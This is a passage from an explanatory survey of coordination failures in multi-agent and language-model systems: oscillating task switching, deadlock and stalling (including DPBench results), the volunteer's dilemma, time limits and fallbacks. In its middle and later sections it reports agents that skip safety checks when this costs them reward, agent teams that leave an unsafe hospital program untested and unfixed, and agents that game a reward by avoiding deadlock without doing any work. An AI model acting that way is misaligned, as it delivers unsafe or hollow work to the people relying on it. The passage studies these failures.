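They then penalized agents for earning less than their partners. In the main comparison, an agent's reward fell by half the amount by which its partner had out-earned it over the last two episodes. Suppose the larger reward is 4 and the smaller is 1. If an agent takes the smaller reward twice while its partner takes the larger, it falls 6 behind, so its latest reward counts as 1 − 3 = −2. If they take turns, each earns 5 over two episodes and neither is penalized. With this change, the researchers no longer observed the endless switching, and the agents learned to take turns sooner.

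The paper is a five-page extended abstract, and the switching was not its main subject. It shows that agents can learn to switch endlessly, but not how common this is, because it does not report how many pairs did so and used only one learning method. It also does not explain why the change in reward stopped the switching. Some pairs with the changed reward instead kept colliding at the same reward, which Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla suspect was due to too little training.

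Several agents that learn at once may also fail to settle because each is adapting to others that are still changing. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 commuters who choose between two routes every day. When a learning car replaced one human driver, it quickly found the best route. With ten learning cars, only two of the algorithms tested found it within 8,000 simulated days. The other algorithms never reached a stable good allocation, though they did not necessarily oscillate regularly.

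### Ways to reduce switching, and what they cost

Designers can discourage a learned policy from switching tasks by penalizing switches in its reward. Wu, Ghadami and colleagues (2022), in *Task Allocation with Load Management in Multi-Agent Teams*, did this for five simulated agents that fought fires and rescued people at two sites. Each agent's input included its previous assignment, so the policy could take the switching penalty into account. The researchers compared policies trained with no penalty, a medium penalty and a high penalty, running 500 trials of each. With the medium penalty, the agents switched less often than with no penalty and finished just as quickly. With the high penalty, they tended to stay where they were, even when this delayed the mission. The agents in this comparison had different abilities, so the result may not carry over to identical ones.

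If agents could go idle without penalty and then take a task anywhere, they could avoid the penalty for moving by idling for one step between tasks. Wu and colleagues prevented this by tying each idle state to a site.

Designers can instead require a minimum commitment, which forbids switching for a time. In *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (2026), robots can revise their choices until they leave their hub. After that, each must continue until it reaches its task or the task expires. But a robot finds out only on arrival whether another has already done the task, so it may make the whole trip for nothing.

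Neither a switching cost nor a commitment time makes identical agents behave differently from one another. If the benefit of leaving task A outweighs the cost for one of the 60 robots, it does for all 60. If all the robots must stay for ten steps and then choose again together, they will switch every ten steps instead of every step. These remedies work well against churning, where the reason to switch is only noise, but they are not enough on their own when the whole team is reacting to the same real surplus.

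Staggered updates provide this help by letting the robots decide at different times. If one robot chosen at random decides at each turn, and leaves if its task is overfull, the team goes from 60/40 to 50/50 in about 18 turns. Then the robots stop switching, provided that news of each move arrives before the next turn. If it arrives later, more robots leave A than should. However, a large team responds slowly to a sudden change, since most of its robots are waiting for their turn.

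Robots can also all decide at once without overshooting if each responds with a low enough probability. In the last column of the table, the quarter-strength response prevents the overshoot, but the team needs four steps to reach 52/48, whereas the full response with a current count would have reached 50/50 in one. Abdallah and Lesser found a similar trade-off in learning. Of the four kinds of policy they compared, the one that made all its choices at random, with learned probabilities, ended with the lowest cost but took the longest to settle. Too much randomness also causes fluctuations. In the model of two queues, giving a few clients the wrong report reduces the oscillation, but giving it to many replaces the oscillation with random imbalances.

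Dornhaus and colleagues designed an algorithm for ants that cannot tell how large a surplus is. It runs in pairs of rounds. In the first round, the ants read the signal with all current workers present. In the second, a few workers pause at random and the ants read the signal again. If both readings show a shortage, idle ants join. If both show a surplus, each worker leaves with a small probability. If the readings disagree, the number of workers is probably about right, so nobody joins or leaves for good. The algorithm is *self-stabilising*, meaning it reaches a good allocation from any starting point, including whatever allocation is in place when demand changes.

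This method can be very slow. One parameter sets how often ants pause and leave. Even at the highest permitted value, an ant on an overcrowded task leaves with a probability of 1/304 per pair of rounds. If the whole colony joins a task that needs only a quarter of the ants, about 210 pairs of rounds pass before half of them have left. A lower value reduces the long-run error but slows the response further. The constants come from a mathematical proof, so a practical version might be faster. The proof also assumes that the tasks need no more than about half the ants and that switching tasks has no penalty.

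Some oscillation is unavoidable in this setting. When the number of workers on a task is almost exactly right, each ant is nearly as likely to receive the wrong signal as the right one. Dornhaus and colleagues prove that ants with limited memory cannot keep every task very close to its target for long, because eventually enough ants will respond to wrong signals to cause a large swing. Their algorithm avoids large swings by allowing small, regular ones around the target.

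## Stalling: agents that wait for one another

Agents that have stopped switching tasks may have stopped working altogether. Two search drones can stall because each occupies a landing pad the other needs, because each hovers and expects the other to search a site, or because each keeps to its own plan for a job that needs them both. These stalls look alike from the ground but need different fixes. Drones that yield more readily are less likely to block each other's pads or stick to conflicting plans, but more likely to leave a site unsearched.

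### Circular waiting

The standard example of stalling is the dining philosophers, a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork at once, no fork is free, and everyone waits for a neighbour to put one down.

The table applies Coffman's four conditions for deadlock to the puzzle and gives a cure for each.

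| Condition | In the puzzle | A cure that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Only one philosopher can hold a fork | Add forks, or give agents separate copies of a file |
| Holding while waiting | A philosopher keeps the first fork while waiting for the second | Take both forks together or neither |
| No seizure | Nobody can take a fork from someone else | A time limit or referee that makes someone put a fork down |
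| A circle of waiting | Each philosopher waits for the next, all the way round | A fixed order for picking up forks |

Numbering the forks from 1 to 5 shows why a fixed order works. Everyone picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first, so a philosopher with one fork is always waiting for a higher-numbered one. Whoever has that fork is either eating or waiting for a still higher number. There are only five forks, so this chain must end with somebody who can eat.

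These cures have drawbacks, which can be large for language-model agents. Databases often make each program lock the records it uses until it finishes, so a program can hold some records while waiting for others. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, reports that language-model agents keep such locks for minutes, while ordinary programs keep them for milliseconds. When many agents wanted the same data, locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the team worked only 1.04 times as fast as agents taking turns. Agents that worked without locks and redid anything that conflicted were only 0.93 times as fast as agents taking turns, and the retries raised token use to 1.83 times the normal amount.

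Moving robots can compete for the space in front of them. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) finds that robots that adjust their movements to avoid collisions come to a standstill when their starting points and goals are symmetrical. Random noise in the controls can prevent this, but is not guaranteed to.

### DPBench

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests copies of a language model on the dining philosophers problem. Hasan and BusiReddyGari published the test in February 2026 and later added models and experiments. At each step, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down its forks or wait. It can see which forks it holds and whether the ones beside it are free, but not the rest of the table. Its instructions are to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. If two philosophers reach for the same fork, the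 lower-numbered one gets it.

The main test had five philosophers, who chose either all at once or one after another. Each of the first three models in the table played 20 episodes per setting, and the others played 30.

| Player | Deadlocks, choosing together | Meals per step | Deadlocks, taking turns | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 | 0% | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 | 60% | 0.078 |
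| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 | 25% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.271 | 0% | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 | 0% | 0.057 |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0.303 | 0% | 0.048 |

When the philosophers chose simultaneously, every model deadlocked more often than random play, although the samples are too small to clearly distinguish GPT-5.2 from random play. This fits the symmetry argument. Philosophers that all make the same choice deadlock as soon as they reach for a fork, whereas five choosing at random would all pick the same side only about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). In a version with three philosophers, each copy of GPT-5.2 reasoned that a consistent order would help and took its right fork first, which caused a deadlock. This was close to the classic solution, but that solution orders the forks themselves, and "right first" means a different fork for each philosopher.

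The deadlock rate is a poor measure of how much work gets done. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked four times as often as random play but ate about 50% more per step.

Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three of the five models. Claude and Grok still stalled, usually without a circular wait. In the Claude episodes that ran out of time, the philosophers alternated between waiting and reaching for forks they could not get, and none of them held two forks or put one down. About 36% of Claude's actions were "wait", compared with 11% of Gemini's. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted these timeouts as deadlocks, but what counts as a deadlock is unclear. Random play with turn-taking averaged only about 1.4 meals in 30 steps, yet none of its episodes counted as deadlocks.

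They then tried to cure the problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash, with everyone again choosing together.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.146 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5% | 0.532 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours | 5% | 0.585 |
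| Instruction to delay sometimes | 0% | 0.275 |
| Fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.733 |

Under the fixed order, even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours therefore reached for the same fork first, and whoever missed it held no fork while waiting. This prevented a deadlock in which every philosopher held one fork and waited for another. The fixed order produced the most meals of these changes, though some philosophers ate far more than others.

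A single round of messages had no detectable effect on Gemini. In the first version of the paper, it appeared to make GPT-5.2 worse, raising its deadlock rate from 25% to 65%. Those messages arrived one step late, after the sender had acted, and agents often did something other than what they had announced. In the tests with three and five rounds, the agents talked before choosing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra rounds from the effect of better timing.

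Gemini's instructions gave it a reason to think about its neighbours and also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to reach for a fork at once. That rule for avoiding the collision may explain why prediction succeeded here, even though Yuan and colleagues found that identical agents predict one another badly when they must divide targets.

With ten philosophers, Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10% and Llama's fell from 76.7% to 16.7%. The rate for random play also fell, from 13.3% to zero, so better coordination may not be the main reason for the drop. A deadlock requires all ten philosophers to hold exactly one fork each, and if they chose sides at random, they would all reach for the same side only once in 512 attempts on average. Adding robots to a warehouse doesn't prevent deadlock in this way, because two robots can block each other while the other eight keep moving.

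### Does the protocol or the model decide?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the failure comes from the protocol (the rules for when agents act and what they exchange), not from a gap in the model's ability. The evidence is strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, which is still far below 90%. But they tested these fixes on no other model, and deadlock rates under the original protocol ranged from 25% to 90% across models. Claude and Grok also kept stalling under a turn-taking protocol that worked for the others.

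Newer models differ just as widely. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026) reported tests in which five philosophers took turns in a shuffled order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These results show that the choice of model matters under a single protocol, but they don't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2, because DPBench used a different set-up.

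The June tests also included Mistral-Small 24B, which deadlocked in only 17% of episodes but never ate a meal. It still earned an average reward of 0.83, close to the best model's 0.87, because the scoring gave 1 point for avoiding deadlock and much less for eating. A meal takes at least three turns, and each philosopher had five, so even a perfect team could have added only 0.1 to its score by eating. Training a policy on such a reward may produce agents that avoid deadlock by doing nothing useful. After one short training run with this reward, Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 90% of episodes, up from 87%, and ate fewer meals.

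Hesitation is also a problem in *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models with different information must defuse a bomb. Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash lost 47 games through failures of execution rather than of communication or reasoning, and hesitation accounted for 46 of them. GPT-5.6 Terra lost only two games through failures of execution.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives more evidence that the model matters. Nine copies of a model each had to send a job to one of two servers, which could complete eight jobs between them. When the researchers gave each copy a different random number without saying what it was for, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6 completed jobs to 7.25. Claude Haiku 5.5's result did not change, and every copy still chose the same server. When given an explicit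 rule for choosing a server from the number, the Haiku copies followed it exactly and averaged nearly 7.5 completed jobs. A rule that works for one model therefore still needs to be tested with any other model that will have to follow it.

### Leaving the task to someone else

Game theorists study mutual deference as the volunteer's dilemma. *Coopshift* (2026), a paper on cooperation among language models, includes a three-player version in which everyone gains 4 if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer loses 1.5. A volunteer therefore ends up with 2.5, while a player who holds back gets 4 if someone else volunteers and nothing if nobody does. The best outcome has exactly one volunteer, but identical players have no way to decide who it should be.

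Suppose they all volunteer with the same probability p. No player gains by changing its own probability when volunteering and holding back pay the same on average:

4 × (1 − (1 − p)²) = 2.5

This gives p ≈ 39%, and the chance that nobody volunteers is about 23%. That chance is 14% with two players and 34% with ten, because each of the ten volunteers only about 10% of the time. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), people in experiments volunteer less often in larger groups, but those groups usually don't fail more often.

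A shared reward does not remove the problem. Suppose searching a site adds 4 to the team's reward and each drone's trip subtracts 1.5. If three identical drones must all go with the same probability, the best one is again 39%, because a higher one would waste too many trips. They would still leave the site unsearched 23% of the time, whereas a team that could pick one drone to go would always search it.

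A similar failure in people is the bystander effect, in which witnesses to an emergency are less likely to help when others are present. A common explanation is diffusion of responsibility, where each person feels less obliged to act. But *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) points out that this cannot explain every case, since some bystanders later say they did not expect anyone else to help.

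Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, report such an effect in language models, but they measured something closer to conformity. A model had to find an identifier by following three linked facts through a system log. The prompt also contained a wrong answer and named fictitious models that would audit the result. When it named two or more, it added that they had all agreed on the wrong answer.

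In one set of tests, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% with no auditors to 23% with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 59% at worst, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was unaffected. A single auditor who endorsed nothing changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and test material. The exception was GPT-5.4 on one set of conversations, where accuracy dropped from 98% to 25%. The model may have done less because someone else would check. Otherwise, the false consensus caused the loss of accuracy. Only one agent was ever working, so agents could not have left a task undone by leaving it to one another.

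In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) do find tasks that agents leave undone. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Either one agent wrote the program alone, or a manager divided the work among eight coders running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

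The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. Across all the models, single agents' programs caught 24 points more of the cases than the teams' programs did. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points, a reduction of 84%. The link between these behaviours and the difference was weaker in a second task, a news recommender. Another model judged these behaviours from the transcripts already knowing each run's result, which may have influenced its judgements.

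Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Putting one coder in charge of safety worked better, and combining this with a written safety specification worked best. The volunteer's dilemma would suggest this result, because giving everyone the same instruction doesn't settle who should act. But the coders were not fully interchangeable, because each had its own part of the program and could treat the whole program as outside its job.

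Agents may also skip a check simply because making it reduces their own reward. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent could give up some of its reward to discover a danger facing its partner. GPT-5.6 Sol always made this check when its share of the benefit was slightly more than the reward it gave up, and never when its share was slightly less, although the team gained either way. Claude Fable 5 made the check 98% of the time even when it lost reward overall. No other agent could have made the check, so the agents that skipped it were not leaving it to a teammate.

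Sometimes an agent is willing to work but waits for permission. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a team of Gemini 3 Flash agents in which one agent had all the remaining tasks. An idle teammate repeatedly offered to take some, congratulated the busy agent on those it finished, and finally decided to "stand by and cheer them on". In that run, 45% of the replies were wasted.

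### When both insist

Agents with the same goal can also hold out against each other because they have different information. *Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023) presents a training environment for studying this. Two agents must agree on one of two rewards, each worth between 0 and 10. Both receive the same amount, but each has its own noisy estimate of each reward's value. If they choose differently, they get nothing that turn and try again. If both switch choices at once, the environment picks a reward at random, so they cannot keep switching past each other.

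Holding out for a better reward usually lowers an agent's total. A pair that always took the left reward would never disagree and would average 5 per turn. Suppose one reward is worth 8 and the other 5. An agent that gives in now earns 5 this turn and about 5 from a new pair of rewards in the next, for a total of 10. If it holds out and its partner yields one turn later, it earns 0 and then 8, for a total of 8. Holding out for a turn is better only if the rewards differ by more than 5, which happens a quarter of the time, and the partner then gives way.

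Rachum and colleagues trained two agents with separate networks and found that the longer one insisted, the more likely the other was to yield, even when the yielding agent's own estimate favoured the other reward. This makes sense if persistence is a sign of a strong estimate. They had also hoped that an agent with less accurate estimates would learn to defer to a better-informed partner, but this did not happen. The three-page paper reports preliminary results from one set-up. It shows how a stand-off can end, but does not measure how common stand-offs are or how often a job remains undone.

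### A stall that looks normal to every drone

Suppose the drones' policy sends whichever drone has more charge to the west site. Each drone radios its charge to the other, but the reports arrive five minutes late, and hovering uses 1.4 percentage points of charge per minute. Drone 1 now has 70% and drone 2 has 68%. The latest report drone 1 has received shows drone 2 at 75%, and the latest report drone 2 has received shows drone 1 at 77%, so each leaves the site to the other.

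Because the batteries only drain, an old report always makes the other drone look fuller than it is. Both drones wait whenever the true difference in their charge (here 2 points) is smaller than the drain during the delay (here 7 points). Both numbers stay the same while the drones wait, so they hover until they no longer have enough charge to fly west.

Neither drone can recognise this as a fault. Drone 1 has followed its policy, its radio works and nothing is in its way. Its data look the same as they would if drone 2 really had more charge and were about to leave. An engineer would have to compare both logs, or notice that nobody is searching the west site, to find the problem. The drones could avoid the stall by comparing charges from the same moment. Five minutes ago drone 1 had 77% and drone 2 had 75%, so drone 1 should go.

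Ezaki and colleagues observed a similar failure in their server experiments. One server had recovered from a breakdown, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. Twelve agents were queueing for the other server, which could handle only two jobs per round. Given either the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never chose to try the recovered server in 1,152 decisions. Each agent had a sensible reason to avoid it, but as long as they all did, none could find out that it was working. Adding a 69-word explanation that the server might recover made almost no difference when the status report was brief. When the report was more detailed and dated each server's information separately, the same explanation led Haiku to try the server 99% of the time and Luna 58%.

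## Time limits and what happens when they expire

A time limit could end the wait of the two drones that each left the west site to the other. If every drone stops waiting after 60 seconds, the stall lasts a minute at most, but the benefit to the team depends on what the drones do next.

### What a limit can count

An *episode limit* ends the whole run after a fixed time, such as 30 minutes from launch. A *decision limit* applies to a single choice, such as ten seconds to settle who goes west. A *progress limit* expires only if the team goes a set time without getting closer to its goal. A *budget* caps a total over the whole job, such as steps, battery charge or the money spent on running a language model.

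These limits stop different failures. Drones that choose a site within a few seconds and then switch to another never exceed a ten-second limit on each decision. A progress limit will stop them if it measures the area searched, but not if it measures movement. An episode limit stops every kind of failure, but often late, so drones that stall in the second minute of a 30-minute mission lose the remaining 28 minutes.

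Designers therefore combine several limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a language-model agent stop when a check confirms success, when it reaches a step limit (typically 20 to 50), when it uses up a budget, or when several steps in a row change nothing. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of multilingual agents, stops an agent after 30 steps or after five identical actions in a row, and records the two endings separately. This makes failures easier to diagnose than in DPBench, which counted timeouts as deadlocks.

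### Choosing a fallback

The fallback is the action an agent takes when its time limit expires. Identical drones that start hovering at the same time also reach their limit at the same time, so the fallback can recreate the original problem. If the rule is "after ten seconds, fly east", both drones fly east. If all five dining philosophers put down their forks after a minute and then reach for the left fork again, the time limit only turns a deadlock into a livelock.

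The table shows what the two drones would earn from their two sites, each worth 10, with different fallbacks.

| Fallback | Team's reward | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Both fly east | 10 | Doesn't separate the drones |
| Fixed priority: drone 1 east, drone 2 west | 20 | Ignores circumstances such as battery charge |
| Random draw | 15 on average | Both choose the same site half the time |
| Central planner | 20 | Needs a working radio link and time to compute |
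| Abandon the task | 0 | Nobody searches, though the drones are free for other work |
| Ask a person | 20 if the answer is right and in time | Uses the person's time and needs a limit of its own |

The drones could also each wait a random length of time. If each picks a whole number of seconds from 1 to 10, they pick the same number only a tenth of the time. Otherwise, one drone leaves first and the other can see where it went.

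Fixed priority looks like the best choice here, but if it works this well, the drones should use it from the start instead of hovering. A time limit makes more sense when the fallback takes more resources than letting the agents settle the allocation themselves, as calling in a planner or a person usually does.

Abandoning a task can be sensible when other tasks are waiting. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which tests language-model agents on tax cases, a control program retries a failed subtask a fixed number of times. If the retries also fail, it marks the case as failed and keeps the record for later analysis.

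### How long to wait

Suppose agents repeatedly draw tasks at random, and each attempt gives everyone a different task with probability p. The chance that the first T attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵀ. For a 99% chance of success, this must be no more than 0.01, so

T ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p)

When two agents each draw one of two tasks at random, they have a 1/2 chance of drawing different tasks, so they need 7 attempts to have at least a 99% chance of succeeding. With five agents and five tasks, the chance that every agent draws a different task is 3.84% per attempt, and they need 118 attempts. Both figures assume that all the agents draw again after every failure.

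Most of that time is unnecessary, because many failed attempts are nearly right. In 38% of first attempts by five agents, three agents each get a task to themselves and the other two pick the same one. If everyone draws again, the team discards three good choices. If agents instead keep any task that no one else picked, the other two draw again from the two remaining tasks and have an even chance of finishing on the next attempt.

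| Agents and tasks | Attempts for 99% success, all redraw | Average attempts | Attempts for 99% success, claims kept | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 4.5 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 47 | 10.7 | 9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 118 | 26 | 9 | 3.5 |

At two seconds per attempt, five agents would need a limit of nearly four minutes if they all redrew, but only 18 seconds if they kept their claims. Keeping claims requires every agent to find out which tasks are taken, as agents could with the lock files in Carlini's compiler project. It also makes the early random choices permanent, which is harmless among interchangeable agents but could send the drone with the least charge to the farthest site.

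The reason to give up after seven attempts is that repeated failure suggests the chance of success was never 50%. The formula alone doesn't justify stopping, because if each attempt did have a 50% chance, the eighth would be as likely to succeed as the first. But two drones whose random-number generators start from the same seed, for example, will make the same draws and collide every time. Suppose one team in ten has this fault. After three failed attempts, the probability that a team is faulty is 47%, and after seven it is 93%.

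A limit can therefore be too short or too long. A limit of three attempts interrupts one healthy team in eight. A limit of seven interrupts only one in 128, but every faulty team wastes four more attempts. Faulty teams also need a different kind of fallback, such as a fixed priority, because another random draw would fail again.

### What agents learn from a limit

During training, the designer also has to choose a reward for unfinished episodes. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla gave their endlessly switching agents a reward of 0 at the cut-off, but wrote that they were not sure of the consequences. A collision also earned 0, so an agent did no worse by stalling until the cut-off than by colliding. A negative reward would have discouraged stalling, but it might also have made a deliberate collision the better option.

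Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right way to treat a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If a mission lasts 30 minutes and nothing afterwards counts, the limit is part of the task, and the agent's input should include the time left. In their simplest example, an agent can stay in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, but every further step in B brings a penalty of 1. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent without the time left in its input can't learn this plan, and the best it can do is never jump.

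Often the limit exists only in training, where designers stop a run so that the next can start from a new situation. This is an artificial cut-off, because in real use the agent would carry on. Many learning methods adjust the estimated value of a state towards a target, which Pardo and colleagues say should differ in the two cases:

- at a true end, target = r
- at an artificial cut-off, target = r + γ × v(next state)

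Here r is the latest reward, γ is the discount factor and v is the agent's estimate of its future return. Suppose a training run stops while a drone is approaching a site, with no reward for the last step and an estimated future return of 9. With γ at 0.9, the target is 8.1 if the program treats the stop as a cut-off, but 0 if the program treats it as a true end. In the second case, the drone learns that approaching a site is sometimes worthless, for no reason that it can observe.

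Pardo and colleagues tested this on a small grid with rewards of 50 and 20 for reaching the two goals, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. An agent whose input included the remaining time learned to move only when it had enough time to reach a goal. An agent that treated the limit as a cut-off learned to go for the more valuable goal, however far away it was. A standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.

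The distinction also matters for safety. When the limit was a true end, a simulated one-legged robot that received the time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, and would have fallen if the run had continued. When the limit was treated as a cut-off, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. All these experiments used single agents. Adding the time to the input would not make two identical drones act differently, since both would receive the same time.

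A limit followed by a fallback fits neither case exactly, because the mission continues but the policy doesn't make the next decision. Training can then produce agents that wait for the fallback. Suppose a central planner assigns the two drones their sites after they have hovered for T steps. The team then earns 20, which discounting reduces to 20 × 0.9ᵀ. If the drones instead choose at random straight away, the team earns 15 on average. If T is 2, waiting is worth 16.2, so training favours hovering until the planner takes over. If T is 3, waiting is worth 14.6, so training favours choosing at once. The designer could also discourage waiting by deducting a penalty from the team's reward each time the planner is used.

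### Robots that call a planner when they get stuck

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, use a progress limit to decide when a learned policy needs help. Each robot normally steers itself towards a series of waypoints. A detector looks for any of three warning signs:

- The robot and a neighbour are both moving slowly, and the neighbour is getting no closer to its target.
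- The robot has not reached its next waypoint within a set time.
- Two robots are each other's most urgent collision risk, and they are about to meet.

A planner then finds collision-free routes for the robots involved on a small grid around them. It plans for one robot at a time, for example in index order, which breaks the symmetry. The robots follow these routes using the same learned policy, then return to normal operation. To prevent rapid switching between the two modes, the system keeps the group fixed for a while and waits before responding to another warning.

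In simulation, robots on opposite sides of a doorway or a narrow corridor had to change places within 1,000 steps (100 seconds). A run succeeded only if every robot arrived without a collision.

| Robots | Doorway, policy alone | Doorway, with planner | Corridor, policy alone | Corridor, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.6% | 100% | 8.8% | 100% |
| 6 | 48.0% | 98.4% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 39.3% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% |

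The improvement is very large, but the exact percentages are doubtful. Wang and colleagues report 100 trials per setting, and no number of successes out of 100 gives the 15.63% in their results. They also did not test the warning signs separately or compare the planner with a simpler fallback, such as random waiting. The experiment shows that the full method works in these two layouts, but not which parts it needs.

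*PC²P* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) did measure the planner's contribution separately, with far more robots on a grid. Its detector compares a robot's last two positions with the two before them. If they match, the robot is either standing still or moving back and forth between two cells. The detector would miss a robot circling a block of four cells. The planner takes over when the robot is stuck and so are all its neighbours that haven't reached their goals.

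Adding the planner raised the success rate from 67% to 77% with 256 robots on a map of 80 by 80 cells, and from 42% to 56% with 512 robots on a map of 120 by 120. With only 128 robots on the smaller map, the policy already succeeded 96.5% of the time alone, and the planner added three percentage points. Information about crowding, which helped prevent stalls, made a bigger difference than the planner, which resolved them. Removing that information cut success in the 512-robot test from 56% to 18%.

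Some systems try to act before a stall begins. *LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) compares the direction from one robot to another with the direction of their relative motion. When the two directions nearly line up, the robots' symmetry could lead to deadlock, so the controller slightly changes their speeds. Chen and Chandra report no collisions or deadlocks in simulated doorways and intersections. But early intervention can disturb robots that would have passed each other anyway.

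A progress detector also needs to measure actual progress, not the policy's predictions. *Stuck in Place* (2026) studies a single learned planner that pushes a block towards a target. In four of its test settings, at least 97% of the failures were stalls, in which the block barely moved over ten planning steps. The planner's model continued to predict progress throughout, so a progress limit based on those predictions would never have expired.

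### Limits in teams of language models

Some teams of language-model agents run without an effective limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 public software projects and confirmed 68 loops, in 47 projects, that could make costly calls indefinitely. In 14 of them, several agents could keep talking to one another with no cap on turns. The scan covered only loops visible in the code, and it doesn't show how often they run out of control in practice.

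Popular toolkits for building agents already offer limits, but a limit has to cover the loop that repeats. If a reviewing agent keeps sending work back to a writing agent, capping the writer at ten steps per draft doesn't limit how many drafts the two agents exchange.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) combines a progress limit with a fallback. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns work to four specialists and judges at each step whether the team is repeating itself or failing to make progress. If so, it adds one to a stall counter. When the counter goes above 2, the Orchestrator considers what may have gone wrong, rewrites the plan and has the specialists start again with their memories cleared. Separate limits on attempts and total time end the run, and the Orchestrator then gives its best guess.

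When Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next, performance on a set of general-assistant questions fell by 31%. The simpler version lacked the plan and the instructions to the specialists as well as the counter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the counter's effect. Even with the full Orchestrator, repeated unproductive actions were the most common problem in the logs. The agents ran on 2024 models and had different jobs, so the result may not carry over to identical agents.

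The Orchestrator judges progress itself, but a program can use simpler signs. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) labels actions repetitive if an agent makes the same tool call with the same details three times in a row, and reasoning stagnant if consecutive steps share more than 75% of their wording. A limit based on repeated calls would miss an agent that alternates between two useless calls. It could also interrupt an agent that has good reason to repeat a call, such as one checking every minute whether a long job has finished.

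Teams that discuss a question often stop after a fixed number of rounds. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) considers this inefficient and suggests stopping when agreement is stable. One round of agreement isn't enough, because the agents may agree by coincidence and then change their answers. Within each round, the team also normally waits for its slowest member, even when enough of the others have already settled on an answer.

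### Stopping too early or too late

In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of stopping an agent too late and too early. They counted the steps an agent wasted after it last completed part of its task, and they measured how much progress it lost by stopping early. They tested single agents that ran on older open models. In one method, a second copy of the model read the history after every step and decided whether the agent should stop.

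| Model and tasks | Success without early stopping | Success with it | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, household tasks | 58.2% | 57.5% | 25.9 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, household tasks | 76.1% | 70.2% | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grid navigation | 41.1% | 16.1% | 27.1 | 6.6 |

Mistral used a fifth fewer steps and performed almost as well, while the small Llama model gave up so early that it lost more than half its successes. The larger Llama model stopped too readily when the instructions listed strict conditions for giving up, so Lu and colleagues gave it more lenient wording. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, some models that chose their own stopping point submitted their answers too early and others too late, so the researchers also ran a version with a fixed number of steps.

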